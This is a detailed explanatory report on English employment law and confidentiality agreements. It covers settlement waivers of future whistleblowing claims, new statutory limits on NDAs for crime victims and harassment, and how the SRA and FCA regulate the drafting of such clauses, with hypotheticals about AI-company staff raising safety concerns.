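Dr Ajaz's lawyer argued that she could still sue over later mistreatment because a clause in her COT3 settled claims "up to the date of this Agreement". The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this clause did not override her promise not to reactivate the issues in her first claim. She therefore could not bring claims over alleged new mistreatment if they depended on the disputed status of the old disclosures.

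The Employment Appeal Tribunal did reject one of the trust's arguments, that the tribunal rules alone barred Dr Ajaz's new claims. Under the rules of the time, a worker who withdrew a claim generally could not bring "the same, or substantially the same, complaint" again once a judge had dismissed it. The appeal tribunal held that a complaint about new mistreatment is a different complaint, even if it rests on the same disclosures. A worker with a more narrowly worded settlement might therefore have been able to sue, although the appeal tribunal left open whether a related common-law rule against reopening decided issues could have stopped the claims.

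The Employment Appeal Tribunal case *Mrs A Darlington v London Borough of Islington* (2026) shows how soon the problem can arise. Mrs Darlington, an early years educator at Hargrave Park School in London, raised a safeguarding issue and complained to Ofsted, the schools inspectorate. After leaving in May 2021, she got an offer from Westbourne, another centre run by Islington council, but lost it when Hargrave Park gave her a poor reference. She believed the reference was poor because of her disclosures. In September the parties signed a COT3 settlement, under which the school replaced the reference with a good one.

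She had already reapplied to Westbourne by then. On 20 October, about a month after the parties signed, Westbourne turned her down despite the new reference. She claimed this was further retaliation for the same disclosures. But the COT3 settled all claims that she "has or may have in the future", including those arising "from events occurring after this agreement".

Her barrister argued that the parties had meant to settle only her dispute with Hargrave Park. He said the council's reading would let it victimise her for the rest of her career. Lord Fairley, the tribunal's president, rejected this and read her waiver broadly, because both sides knew about her new application when they signed. He also held that they must have known of an earlier Court of Appeal ruling that former employees can bring whistleblowing claims, so they must have foreseen that she might bring another.

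Lord Fairley's conclusion concerned claims based on "the same allegedly protected disclosures". He did not decide whether the COT3 would have barred a claim over a new disclosure. Her appeal also concerned the meaning of the agreement, not whether section 43J or public policy should limit such waivers.

### Speaking again after a settlement

Suppose the robotics engineer stays at the company after settling through a COT3 worded like Mrs Darlington's. A year later, a manager who still resents the original report cuts the engineer's pay. A claim over the pay cut would probably fail, because it would depend on a disclosure covered by the settlement.

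If the engineer instead finds that someone has switched off the emergency stops again, reports it, and the company retaliates, the engineer is in a better position because the report is a new disclosure about new facts. The company could cite the words "events occurring after this agreement", but Lord Fairley tied those words to the old allegations. The engineer would still have to show that the new report, and not just the old one, influenced the company's decision.

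The hardest case is a worker who lawfully repeats the original disclosure, as Dr Ajaz was free to do. The engineer could argue that telling the Health and Safety Executive for the first time is a new disclosure, even if the facts are old. The company would reply that the parties have already settled whether those facts amount to a protected disclosure. No appellate court appears to have resolved this, so a worker may be free to repeat a warning but have no remedy if the employer punishes them for it. New evidence, for example that the danger has continued, would strengthen the worker's claim.

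Leaving the company does not end the protection. Employment Cases Update's *Onyango v Adrian Berkeley T/A Berkeley Solicitors* describes a man who made a disclosure after leaving a law firm and alleged that this led to accusations of forgery and dishonesty and an investigation by the solicitors' regulator. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a tribunal could hear his claim. Octon-Burke therefore seems wrong to suggest that a disclosure made after a termination agreement could not make the former employer liable, because it could no longer dismiss the worker or cause them a detriment. In *Woodward v Abbey National Plc*, the 2006 ruling that Lord Fairley relied on, Lord Justice Ward said that the law should protect whistleblowers "whenever the retribution is exacted". According to DAC Beachcroft's *Whistleblowing*, a 2025 appeal confirmed that former workers are protected where the detriment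 is closely connected to the employment relationship.

An employer that breaks a settlement may also lose the waiver's protection. Dr Ajaz argued that the trust had broken theirs by failing to carry out the plan for her return to clinical practice. The argument failed because she had never claimed to have treated the agreement as over, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether the breach was serious enough to end it.

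### Finality and retaliation paid for in advance

Employers have a good argument for wanting waivers to cover future claims. A company that pays to end a dispute about whether a disclosure was protected doesn't want to fight over it again whenever the worker misses a promotion or fails to get a job, especially as witnesses leave and memories fade. Employment Law Worldview's *Clarity covers a multitude of sins* adds that negotiating someone's departure would be of little use to employers if the agreement could not cover claims about the coming termination. Workers benefit too, since an employer will probably pay more for a settlement that rules out further claims.

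The argument is weaker when the two sides will keep dealing with each other. A worker can put a rough value on a promotion already lost, but cannot know what a resentful manager will do over the next ten years. If a £30,000 settlement covers both past and future retaliation, a tribunal may not make the employer pay any more for retaliating again over the old disclosure. The risk is greatest for someone like Dr Ajaz, who still worked for the trust, or Mrs Darlington, whose former employer ran other places where she might want to work.

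The employment judge who first heard Clifford's case upheld the waiver but saw a similar danger. He said that a victim of sexual harassment could not settle one claim and also give up the right to sue over future harassment, because this would leave them without a remedy. Baker McKenzie's *EAT confirms settlement agreement can waive future discrimination claims* notes that the appeal judge did not comment on this point or identify any limit on waiving future claims. The employment judge's reasoning could also apply to whistleblowers. Retaliation against one worker also discourages colleagues from reporting dangers, even though they have not signed anything or received any money.

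For now, a worker's main safeguard is the wording of the waiver. The worker can ask for it to cover only events before the date of signing and to expressly exclude later retaliation for the same disclosures. Lord Fairley observed that the parties in *Darlington* could have defined the waiver's scope more narrowly but had not. An independent adviser ought to raise this before a worker signs a settlement agreement, but a worker who agrees a COT3 may not have an adviser.

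## What do the newer laws on crime and harassment add?

Whistleblowing law does little for people who want to talk about what happened to them. A worker assaulted by their manager may need to tell a partner or a counsellor, but doing so would rarely count as a protected disclosure. Parliament has passed three Acts since 2024 that limit promises of silence about crime, harassment and discrimination. As of 6 December 2026, the only new ban on NDAs in force is the narrowest, section 17 of the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024, which lets victims of crime speak to certain people for certain purposes. The government has announced that a wider version of section 17 and a separate ban covering harassment and discrimination at work will start in January 2027.

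### Who counts as a victim of crime

Section 17 of the *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024* voids a term "in so far as it purports to preclude" a victim from making certain disclosures. Section 43J uses almost the same words, so under Section 17 too, a clause can be void for some disclosures but still binding for others.

But section 17 covers any agreement, whoever the parties are. The government's guidance for businesses, *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024* (2025), confirms that it applies outside employment, so a self-employed consultant or a customer can rely on it. If the law of England and Wales applies to the agreement, section 17 could also cover a promise to an employer's parent company, which section 43J may not cover.

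A victim is someone who has suffered harm as a direct result of being subjected to a crime, even if they have not told the police and nobody has been convicted. Someone who reasonably but wrongly believes they are a victim has the same protection.

The explanatory notes to the *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024* (2024) also include as victims people harmed by seeing, hearing or directly experiencing a crime against somebody else. Government documents tend to call these people "direct witnesses", as does a memorandum on a later bill published by UK Parliament, but the term omits the requirement that they were harmed. A worker who develops anxiety after watching a manager assault a colleague may qualify, but an accountant who finds evidence that the company defrauded its customers usually won't.

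### Whom a victim can tell now

*The Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2025* (2025) brought section 17 of the Act fully into force on 1 October 2025. Section 17 protects a disclosure only if it is about the crime that harmed the speaker and both its recipient and its purpose are on the section's list.

| Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Police, or another body that investigates or prosecutes crime | Helping that body do so |
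| Qualified lawyer | Getting legal advice |
| Member of a regulated profession, such as a doctor or social worker | Getting professional support |
| Victim support service | Getting support |
| Regulator of a profession | Co-operating with the regulator |
| Criminal Injuries Compensation Authority | Claiming compensation |
| Court or tribunal | Challenging the Authority's decision on a claim |
| Child, parent or partner | Getting support |

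A victim can also speak to someone authorised to receive the information on behalf of one of these professionals or bodies, such as a law firm's receptionist or a police interpreter.

Through the Permitted Disclosures Regulations 2025, which took effect on 12 December 2025, ministers added the Criminal Injuries Compensation Authority to the original list, along with the courts and tribunals that hear challenges to its decisions. The Authority pays people injured by violent crime. According to Westminster Brief's *Draft Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 (Permitted Disclosures) Regulations 2025* (2025), the minister told Parliament that the change would cover the whole legal process for seeking this compensation, including the few cases that reach a court. The regulations also widened the definition of "qualified lawyer" to include foreign lawyers registered with the Law Society.

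The list has some odd gaps. The guidance on the *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024* treats the Health and Safety Executive, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office as bodies that investigate or prosecute crime, so a victim can go to them unprompted. But section 17 covers a patient assaulted by a doctor only if they are co-operating with the General Medical Council, for example by answering its questions during an investigation, and not if they contact the Council first. Nor does it cover telling a sibling, a close friend or a retired lawyer.

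A confidentiality term still binds a victim whose "primary purpose" in telling someone is to release the information into the public domain, even if that person is on the list. The guidance gives the example of a victim who talks to a lawyer so that the lawyer can act as a spokesperson. But a victim who wanted legal advice should not lose protection because the story later leaks.

Suppose a manager assaults an office worker, who signs a settlement on 1 November 2025 promising never to tell anyone. The worker can still tell the police, a solicitor, a counsellor and a husband or wife. Telling a sister or a newspaper could breach the contract. Section 17 also does not cover a compensation claim to the Authority, because the worker signed before 12 December.

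People who signed before 1 October 2025 have to rely on older law. At common law, according to the guidance, no NDA can validly stop anyone from reporting a crime to the police or to an appropriate regulatory or statutory body. This rule covers witnesses and bystanders as well as victims, but gives no general right to talk to family or friends.

Section 17(4) lets ministers extend the ban to a term that penalises people for speaking without forbidding it, by imposing "an obligation or liability in connection with a permitted disclosure". One example is a term requiring the office worker to repay the settlement money after seeing a counsellor. Ministers would hardly need this power if the word "preclude" already covered such terms. An employer could therefore argue that section 43J, which also uses "preclude", doesn't cover a term that cancels a whistleblower's shares. That argument has some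 force, but an Act passed in 2024 is weak evidence of what Parliament meant in 1998, and Parliament may have wanted the power only to remove doubt.

### The replacement for section 17

The government decided that this list was too narrow. In October 2025, weeks after section 17 came into force, it announced a broader replacement. The replacement became part of the Victims and Courts Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm BDBF's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

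Section 6 of that Act replaces all of section 17. Wiggin's *NDAs* (2026) quotes the central provision, which voids any term that purports to stop a victim from making "an allegation of, or a disclosure of information relating to, relevant criminal conduct". The new version drops the lists of recipients and purposes and the exclusion for publicity. A victim will be able to talk to anyone for any reason, unless the NDA is an "excepted agreement", meaning one that meets conditions set by ministers.

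The new version also covers how any other party to the agreement responded to the crime or to an allegation about it. So the office worker could tell a newspaper about the assault and add that the company had quietly moved the manager to another branch. This matters because an employer may have more to fear from a story about a cover-up than from one about the original crime.

The speaker must still be a victim of the crime they disclose. An employee assaulted at work gains no right to reveal that the company also evaded tax. The clause the government tabled in October 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, would bind the Crown but exempt agreements made for the intelligence services and some agreements with members of the special forces. The clause contains no power to extend the ban to terms that impose an obligation or liability, so the question about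 penalties remains.

### Harassment and discrimination at work

The Employment Rights Act 2025 inserts section 202A into the 1996 Act, which also contains the whistleblowing rules. The section will void any term in an agreement between an employer and a worker to the extent that the term would stop the worker from alleging harassment or discrimination, disclosing information about it, or talking about how the employer responded.

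The Act takes its definitions of discrimination and harassment from the Equality Act 2010. Discrimination includes refusing to promote someone because of their race, or failing to make reasonable adjustments for a disabled worker. Harassment means unwanted conduct that is sexual or relates to a characteristic such as race, sex or disability, and that violates someone's dignity or creates a hostile environment for them. Harassment also includes treating someone worse because they rejected or submitted to such conduct. Ordinary bullying isn't enough, so an NDA about a manager who shouts at everybody could still be binding.

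The harassment or discrimination must also be linked to the workplace. Either the person accused must be the employer or one of its workers, or the victim must be the worker who signed the NDA or a colleague. The Department for Business and Trade's consultation paper, *Make Work Pay* (2026), gives examples. A worker can talk about being harassed by a client or seeing their employer harass a customer, but section 202A does not help a worker who sees one client harass another.

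The worker does not need to be the victim, or to believe that speaking out is in the public interest. A complaint as vague as Karen Kilraine's does not count as whistleblowing, but section 202A would protect a worker who made a bare allegation, such as "my manager sexually harassed me", to a friend, a journalist or a future employer. Defamation law would still apply, because section 202A affects only what the worker has promised in an agreement.

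For the same reason, it does not by itself protect a worker from dismissal. A worker punished for speaking would need to claim under whistleblowing law or under the Equality Act, which forbids employers to victimise people who complain of discrimination.

Section 202A leaves out many people whom whistleblowing law protects. An agency worker can make a protected disclosure about the company where they work, but section 202A will not affect an NDA between the two, because the worker has no contract of the necessary kind with that company. The same applies to staff on secondment who sign an NDA for their host. The section also omits self-employed people, many people on work experience and some NHS practitioners. The Act excludes the armed forces and the intelligence services, but includes the police. Ministers can extend the section by regulation to most of the civilian groups it omits, and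 the consultation covered which ones they should choose.

### What would make an NDA an excepted agreement?

Both new bans let ministers exempt agreements that meet certain conditions. The government consulted on conditions for section 202A from 15 April to 8 July 2026. According to *Make Work Pay*, an excepted agreement would have to satisfy five main conditions:

- an insured, independent adviser has explained in writing what the NDA means and what it cannot lawfully forbid
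- after getting that advice, the worker has told the employer in writing that they want the agreement
- the worker can withdraw without penalty within 14 days of making the agreement
- everyone involved gets a written copy in a format they can use
- the harassment or discrimination has already happened, or someone alleges that it has

These were proposals, and the paper stressed that the government's final position could differ.

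The last condition would have the widest effect. Under the proposal, a confidentiality clause that a worker signed on joining could never be an excepted agreement, so it could not stop them from talking about later harassment. To prevent that, an employer would have to negotiate a new NDA after each incident.

The condition on independent advice poses a problem for COT3s, which currently don't require any. The government consulted on whether an Acas conciliator could count as the independent adviser. This would keep COT3s quick and cheap, but a conciliator helps both sides and does not represent the worker. A worker deciding whether to give up the right to speak would therefore get help that is less on their side than the advice given on a settlement agreement. The government did not propose making employers pay for advice, though many already contribute.

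It was also unsure whether employers should be allowed to suggest confidentiality. A ban would reduce the pressure on workers to sign, but a passing remark by someone in human resources might then prevent an excepted agreement that the worker wanted. The alternative is to let employers raise the subject and rely on the other conditions to protect workers.

The cooling-off period is harder to fit around tribunal hearings. A survey of 500 human resources professionals by the law firm Birketts, cited in the consultation, found that 62% of tribunal claims settle before the final hearing, with about 24% settling the day before it. If a worker settles the day before a hearing, the tribunal cancels it, and the worker then withdraws from the settlement during the cooling-off period, a new hearing might be a year or more away. The consultation therefore asked whether a shorter period would be better,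 and whether workers should be able to waive it.

A worker who withdraws from the NDA might also lose the rest of the settlement. Someone who had agreed to take £30,000 would then have to give it up to regain the right to speak. The government also considered letting workers withdraw from the confidentiality clause alone. That would give them a freer choice, but an employer paying partly for silence would probably offer less if the worker could speak and keep the money.

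Ministers might also limit how long the silence lasts, and the consultation mentioned three years as a possible maximum. Prince Edward Island in Canada requires a "set and limited duration", while in Ireland the silence lasts indefinitely unless the employee chooses otherwise.

Even under an excepted agreement, the worker could still tell certain people what happened. The proposed list builds on the current section 17. It adds tax advisers, trade union representatives and employment advice services, and widens close family to include siblings, grandparents, aunts and uncles. It would also let a worker approach a regulator without waiting to be asked. Friends would remain off the list, because the government thought "friend" was too vague and that employers might otherwise refuse to agree to confidentiality, but the two sides could name a particular friend in the agreement. The government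 had not decided whether to include prospective employers, who might ask why someone left their last job.

Section 43J would also still apply to an excepted agreement, because section 202A expressly preserves other laws that make terms void. A worker who has met every condition for confidentiality can therefore still make a protected disclosure.

The conditions for excepted agreements with victims of crime may end up different from the workplace ones. BDBF points out that some of the workplace proposals may not suit NDAs made in other settings. An assault at work may be both a crime and harassment, so an employer in England and Wales that wanted an enforceable promise of silence about it would apparently have to satisfy both sets of conditions.

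### Should victims be able to promise silence?

Campaigners want as few exceptions as possible. Zelda Perkins, a former assistant to the film producer Harvey Weinstein who broke her own NDA in 2017, founded Can't Buy My Silence UK. She welcomed the government's plans but said the protections must "go far enough" and cover everyone who needs them. In *NDAs must never be used to silence victims*, the Liberal Democrat MP Moran (2026) argued that the law should protect everyone and cautioned that the commitment still had to be carried out.

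There is a good case for a complete ban. In its consultation, the government accepts that some employers have exploited their power over workers to get NDAs signed, and that this has sometimes left perpetrators in place to offend again. The people harmed next had no say in the agreement. A worker's written preference for confidentiality is also weak evidence of what they want if the employer will pay only in return for silence. Employers could turn the conditions into a routine: a standard letter of advice, a standard email from the worker and a 14-day wait.

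Some claimants, however, want confidentiality themselves. The consultation gives the example of a worker who wants to bring a distressing experience to an end. The government's October 2025 announcement, *Victims freed from silence under NDA reform*, said both parties may genuinely want to keep certain details private. Two of the five people who complained about Sir Philip Green supported the injunction against the *Telegraph*.

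Under a complete ban, these workers could still choose to stay silent, and neither new law would prevent an employer from making a binding promise to keep a worker's complaint private. But workers could no longer promise their own silence in exchange for money. According to the consultation, even a time limit on confidentiality could lead to lower offers. How much workers would lose depends on how much of a typical settlement pays for silence rather than for dropping the claim. A worker with a strong tribunal claim could still negotiate a valuable settlement for dropping it.

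A better objection is that section 202A lets any worker talk about harassment of a colleague, whether or not the victim agrees. Suppose a worker settles a sexual harassment complaint and wants nobody to know about it. The employer could not rely on an ordinary confidentiality clause to stop a witness from talking about it. It would need an excepted agreement with the witness too, and the witness might refuse. Privacy law might help the victim, but going to court is slow and expensive. Banning all exceptions would make this problem worse.

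### Sexual harassment as whistleblowing

Since 6 April 2026, the list of wrongdoing that workers can blow the whistle on has included sexual harassment, as Ashurst's *The Employment Rights Act* (2026) explains. Many reports of sexual harassment could qualify before then because they revealed a crime or a breach of a legal obligation, but workers no longer have to fit their reports into one of those categories.

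The law firm Gordons (2026) notes that the worker must still meet the requirements of reasonable belief and public interest. The public interest test may be hard to meet if a worker complains about a single incident that affected nobody else, though not necessarily if the harassment was serious. Racial harassment was not added, so a worker who reports it must still show, for example, that it breached a legal obligation.

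The change may matter most to people with old NDAs. Section 202A will not affect an agreement signed in 2022, but section 43J applies regardless of when the worker signed. A worker with a 2022 agreement can therefore probably now report sexual harassment to their employer or an appropriate regulator, whatever the agreement says.

### What changes in January 2027?

On 24 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* announced that the government had brought both new bans forward to January, without naming a day. This replaces earlier dates, such as the September 2027 start for section 202A given in Crossland Solicitors' guide *Employment Rights Act 2025*.

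Until then, the old section 17 remains the law. The official text of the *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024*, updated to 26 November 2026, still contains the list of recipients and the exclusion for publicity. BDBF says that ministers need to make regulations to bring the replacement into force. Section 202A has been in force since January 2026 only so that ministers can make regulations under it, so a worker who tells a journalist about harassment in December 2026 cannot yet rely on it.

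The announcement promised victims of crime "complete freedom over who they speak to" without mentioning excepted agreements, which both Acts allow. If a ban started before ministers had set any conditions for these agreements, none could qualify as an exception until they did.

Section 202A will apply only to agreements made after it comes into force, and the Prime Minister's Office likewise referred to "all new NDAs" between workers and employers. The Office did not limit the new rule for victims of crime in the same way, but it is still unclear whether that rule will cover earlier agreements. This may depend on the regulations that bring the rule into force. A victim who signed in 2025 or 2026 may therefore not be free to speak to the press in January.

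Freelancers will have to wait longer for protection against NDAs about harassment. The government said that in 2027 it would set out its next steps on NDAs outside the workplace, including those that silence freelancers and fans.

The table compares the new laws with section 43J.

| | Section 43J | Section 17 now | New section 17 | Section 202A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speaker** | Workers, including most agency workers | Victims of crime | Victims of crime | Workers, but usually not agency workers in dealings with the hirer |
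| **Subject** | Listed wrongdoing, including sexual harassment since 6 April 2026 | The crime that harmed the speaker | That crime and the other party's response | Harassment or discrimination linked to the workplace, and the employer's response |
| **Recipient** | Employer, lawyer or prescribed person; others on stricter conditions | Listed people, for listed purposes | Anyone, unless the agreement is excepted | Anyone, unless the agreement is excepted |
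| **Public-interest test** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Agreements covered** | Between worker and employer | Any | Any | Between worker and employer |
| **Start date** | July 1999 | 1 October 2025, for agreements signed from then | January 2027 (announced) | January 2027 (announced), for new agreements |
| **Territory** | Great Britain | England and Wales | England and Wales | Great Britain |

### Why the new laws rarely cover a safety warning

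Suppose a researcher at an AI company in London discovers that a new model gives users working instructions for attacking hospital computers. Managers know this but tell customers that the model has passed its safety tests. The researcher has signed an NDA covering all test results.

The researcher is not a victim of crime, because knowing about a crime or having tried to prevent it doesn't make someone a victim. The danger may be serious, but it has not yet harmed anyone. If the managers' statement amounts to fraud, its victims are the customers who relied on it. If someone later uses the model to attack a hospital, the victims will be the people harmed by the attack.

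The researcher is also not disclosing harassment or discrimination. Section 202A has no category for danger to the public, and according to the consultation paper, the planned rules do not concern NDAs protecting trade secrets or sensitive commercial information. The researcher therefore has to rely on section 43J and meet its stricter tests.

There are exceptions. If a manager threatens the researcher with violence for raising the problem, the researcher may be a victim of crime. They could then talk about the threat and probably explain what prompted it. The phrase "information relating to" the crime is broad but unlikely to cover publishing the full test results. If managers dismissed a woman's warnings but acted on the same warnings from men, she could describe the discrimination. How much technical detail she could include would depend on how closely it related to her allegation.

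Section 202A may be more useful where discrimination is itself the safety problem. For example, the company might use its own model to screen job applicants, and the model might mark down women. If that amounts to discrimination by the employer, the new law appears to let a researcher tell anyone about it, even though the victims don't work for the company. This is less clear if the company only sells the model and a customer uses it to reject women, because the customer may then be the one discriminating.

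The new laws will therefore produce strange results for AI staff. A researcher who signs a standard NDA in February 2027 could tell a journalist about sexual harassment at a safety meeting without passing any public-interest test, but would have to satisfy the much stricter conditions for whistleblowing to the press to tell the same journalist about the danger discussed there.

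## What do regulators require when these clauses are drafted?

Section 43J doesn't penalise an employer for writing a void term, but solicitors in England and Wales can face disciplinary action under Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) standards if they draft one or threaten to enforce it. Some financial firms must mention whistleblowing in settlement agreements. Most other employers, including AI companies, receive only advice on drafting these clauses.

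### The SRA's warning notice

The SRA's *Use of non disclosure agreements (NDAs)* (2018), a warning notice last updated in August 2024, explains how the SRA applies its codes of conduct to NDAs. The codes contain solicitors' binding duties. For example, paragraph 7.5 of the code for individual solicitors forbids them to try to stop anyone from giving information to the SRA or to any other body that regulates, investigates or prosecutes in the public interest. A client's instructions do not excuse a breach of these rules.

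The notice covers solicitors who draft, negotiate, advise on or enforce an NDA, or who sign one themselves. It applies to a confidentiality clause inside a longer contract as well as to a separate document, and it applies even if both sides have lawyers. Under the notice, a solicitor must not use an NDA to prevent, impede or deter someone from:

- reporting a crime, or co-operating with a criminal investigation or prosecution
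- reporting misconduct to the SRA or another regulator
- making a protected disclosure
- making a disclosure that the law requires
- talking about the agreement to a lawyer, tax adviser, doctor or counsellor who has a duty of confidentiality

The word "deter" makes these duties wider than section 43J, which covers only terms that "preclude" a protected disclosure. It is unclear whether section 43J voids a warranty that the worker knows of no wrongdoing. But the SRA's example of an improper term is a warranty that the worker knows of no reason to make a permitted disclosure, combined with a clawback if the warranty is false. A solicitor could therefore face discipline for drafting a term that a court might uphold.

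Solicitors must not propose a clause they know to be unenforceable, or threaten to sue over one. A solicitor who was honestly unsure about the law might not break that rule. But the SRA also forbids warranties, indemnities and clawbacks that improperly inhibit permitted disclosures, whatever the solicitor intended. An NDA also must not give the signer the impression that they can't make such disclosures.

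The SRA also objects to certain ways of getting a signature, such as setting artificial deadlines, discouraging the other side from taking legal advice or refusing to let them keep a copy. Solicitors must take particular care if the other side is vulnerable or has no lawyer.

The NDA must be in plain English and make clear what the worker can disclose and to whom. The worker's own solicitor should explain it, preferably in writing. The employer's solicitor doesn't have to give the worker legal advice. The SRA also expects firms to consider whether the client needs an NDA.

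If a solicitor breaks the rules, the SRA can issue a letter of advice, a warning, a rebuke or a fine, or restrict how the solicitor practises. It can also take the case to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, an independent body that can strike a solicitor off. None of this compensates the worker or changes whether the clause is valid.

### What the SRA found in solicitors' files

The SRA's *Thematic Review* (2023) surveyed 150 firms that do employment work and visited 25 of them to interview lawyers and read files. Most of the NDAs it examined complied with the warning notice. It found no direct evidence that solicitors had deliberately drafted clauses to stop people from reporting misconduct.

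They did find that many solicitors gave the clauses little thought. Of the 25 firms, 21 used templates, but only six had ever questioned whether a client needed an NDA, and only three gave staff specific training on NDAs. About a third of the lawyers interviewed didn't know about the warning notice. Some of the others wrongly believed it didn't apply if both sides had lawyers.

In a minority of cases this led to bad drafting. One firm had three templates with no exceptions for protected disclosures, regulators or the police. At a large firm, a lawyer mistakenly used an out-of-date template for an employee accused of a serious crime. The agreement allowed disclosure to the authorities only "as required by law", and the two sides drafted and signed it within a day. Another agreement required a worker who broke it to repay the whole settlement and their notice pay, and to cover the employer's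 legal costs. None of the 25 firms had taken action against anyone for breaking an NDA, but the SRA thought clauses like this could still cause anxiety and deter reporting.

The files in the review also suggest that independent advice may give limited protection, because a worker can have a lawyer and still not know what they remain free to say. Employers typically gave workers seven days to sign and paid £250 to £750 towards a lawyer. One sole practitioner said that £250 was not enough to advise anyone adequately, since a director charges £300 an hour. A lawyer at another small firm, who had two and a half hours for each fixed-fee case, gave no specific advice on confidentiality or its exceptions because clients cared more about other terms. Yet in *ABC v Telegraph*, the Court of Appeal gave weight to each employee having had independent legal advice.

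One law firm noticed that a clause against criticising the employer was too broad to enforce, and advised its client not to challenge it in case the employer replaced it with a valid one. The advice was sensible for that client, but it left the employer free to use the same clause on workers whose lawyers might not spot the problem.

Solicitors seldom challenge or report each other's drafting, so the number of complaints probably understates the problem. Only 14 of the 150 firms had ever told another firm that a clause in one of these agreements seemed unethical or unenforceable, and just three of them had told the SRA.

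Law firms also use NDAs with their own staff. Fourteen of the 25 firms received a total of 112 complaints about inappropriate behaviour over five years, and 47 of these ended in settlements containing NDAs. The firms upheld 18 complaints at least in part and reported ten to the SRA.

### Have solicitors faced discipline?

The best-known case concerned a settlement signed in 1998. According to the SRA's *Solicitors Regulation Authority v Solicitor Z*, Mark Mansell acted for an employer in settling two people's claims, one of whom had alleged sexual assault or attempted rape. New Law Journal's *Proceedings against A&O partner stayed* (2021) identifies the accused man as Harvey Weinstein. The SRA argued that the agreement purported to restrict the complainants from going to the police, co-operating fully with criminal proceedings and getting medical treatment. Mansell denied wrongdoing and said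 that, properly read, the agreement did none of those things.

The tribunal held that there was a case to answer, but in January 2021 it halted the proceedings because medical experts for both sides agreed that a trial would put Mansell's life at significant risk. It therefore never decided whether drafting the agreement was misconduct.

Other cases have been about complaints to the SRA itself. Legal Futures' *Solicitors rebuked for settlement agreement clauses* describes how the SRA rebuked Nicholas Moran for negotiating a settlement that required someone to withdraw a complaint against his client and make no more, and Ian Penman for trying to get a complainant to drop a complaint against Penman himself. According to Legal Futures' *Solicitor rebuked for settlement agreement demand*, the SRA also rebuked Parminder Dhillon for proposing a term that would have stopped her former law firm from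 reporting her to any regulator, even though the firm refused it. Her rebuke also covered her handling of confidential client data.

A tribunal has revoked at least one of these rebukes, which the SRA gave to the solicitor Liam Connolly. Legal Futures' *Tribunal revokes SRA rebuke of solicitor over client complaint* reports that a former client wanted a refund of £2,616 in fees, and Connolly made an offer that would also have settled any "regulatory action". He told her she was free to go to the SRA but couldn't then accept the offer. When she objected, he removed the term. Connolly admitted breaking paragraph 7.5, but the tribunal considered this a minor or moderate breach and found the rebuke disproportionate. The Law Gazette understands that the SRA spent £16,225 defending the rebuke, although its own investigations officer had recommended overturning it.

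The overall numbers of complaints and regulatory actions are small. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators, summarised the evidence it had gathered in *Misuse of non-disclosure agreements* (2024). According to Legal Futures' *SRA takes action in 24 cases of alleged NDA misuse*, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) told the Board that since January 2023 it had issued 11 letters of advice, six warnings, six rebukes and one fine. Financial News' *Legal watchdog receives more than 40 complaints about misuse of NDAs* reported at least 41 complaints between April 2020 and April 2024, of which the SRA investigated 28. The journalist Hencke says that fewer than five led to warning letters. He also points out that these figures cover only complaints that were solely about NDAs, which may explain why the total seems low beside the 24 cases.

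In November 2026, after the Prime Minister announced the new limits on NDAs, the SRA's chief executive, Sarah Rapson, said that improper use of NDAs fell below the standards expected of solicitors. She said that a client's best interests are "never a justification for silencing people who have a legitimate issue to raise" (So, 2026, *UK government seeks to stem the use of NDAs to silence individuals*). She promised action where the SRA finds misconduct but announced no new rules.

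Some doubt whether the SRA can deliver this. That same week, the legal journalist Rose (2026) reported in *MPs* that MPs were concerned it was "not equipped" to hold solicitors to account for oppressive litigation. A September High Court ruling on privileged material, which includes confidential legal advice, may also make investigations harder. The ruling came in a dispute between the SRA and the law firm Carter-Ruck. Critics quoted by Rose (2026), in *Carter-Ruck ruling leaves SRA "toothless", campaigners warn*, said it had left the SRA "little more than a paper tiger". The SRA plans to seek permission to appeal directly to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *SRA Takes Carter-Ruck Privilege Fight To Top UK Court*. The ruling could matter for NDAs because a worker can show the SRA the clause, but the best evidence of why the employer wanted it may be in the employer's exchanges with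 its lawyers.

### Barristers and in-house lawyers

The Bar Standards Board (BSB), which regulates barristers in England and Wales, promised MPs guidance on NDAs in 2018. It then decided that guidance was "neither necessary nor appropriate" and that Parliament should tighten the rules, according to Legal Futures' *Unnecessary*. Barristers are still bound by the Core Duties in *The BSB Handbook*, which include acting with integrity and normally apply even to barristers who are not registered to practise. A barrister who drafts an abusive NDA could therefore face discipline, but barristers have been warned less specifically than solicitors.

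Legal executives, who are specialist lawyers regulated by CILEx Regulation, have guidance closer to the SRA's. *Misuse of Non-disclosure Agreements (NDAs)* is not part of CILEx Regulation's formal rules, but the regulator takes it into account when considering complaints.

The SRA's warning notice expressly covers a company's in-house solicitors. The company's wishes don't excuse them from following the rules. If it insists on an improper clause, they must consider whether they can keep acting for it, which is a much harder decision when the client is also their employer.

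In-house lawyers also have less protection as whistleblowers, because a lawyer's disclosure of legally privileged information does not qualify for protection. The whistleblowing charity Protect told the Legal Services Board that, in its view, an in-house lawyer who signs a settlement agreement can't rely on section 43J for such information. Legal Futures reports that Protect wanted these lawyers to be able to make protected disclosures to the SRA or the Board, which could pass the information on. An in-house lawyer at an AI company who advised on a safety failure may therefore be less free to report it than the engineer who discovered it.

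Other workers can report a solicitor's improper NDA to the SRA. The SRA was not a prescribed person for whistleblowing in 2023, but it said in its response to the government's 2026 consultation on NDAs that it had since become a designated body under the Public Interest Disclosure Act. The report must still meet the usual tests for a protected disclosure.

### The FCA rule for financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, puts the duty on the employer instead of the lawyer. Its *SYSC 18.5 Settlement agreements with workers* requires a firm to include a term in any settlement agreement making clear that nothing in the agreement prevents the worker from making a protected disclosure.

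The FCA also supplies a model sentence stating that "nothing precludes" the named worker from making a protected disclosure under the Employment Rights Act 1996, including one about matters already disclosed to somebody else. Firms can use other words with the same meaning, but using the model tends to show that they have complied. The wording on earlier disclosures helps a worker who has reported a problem internally and might otherwise think that the settlement stops them from repeating it to a regulator.

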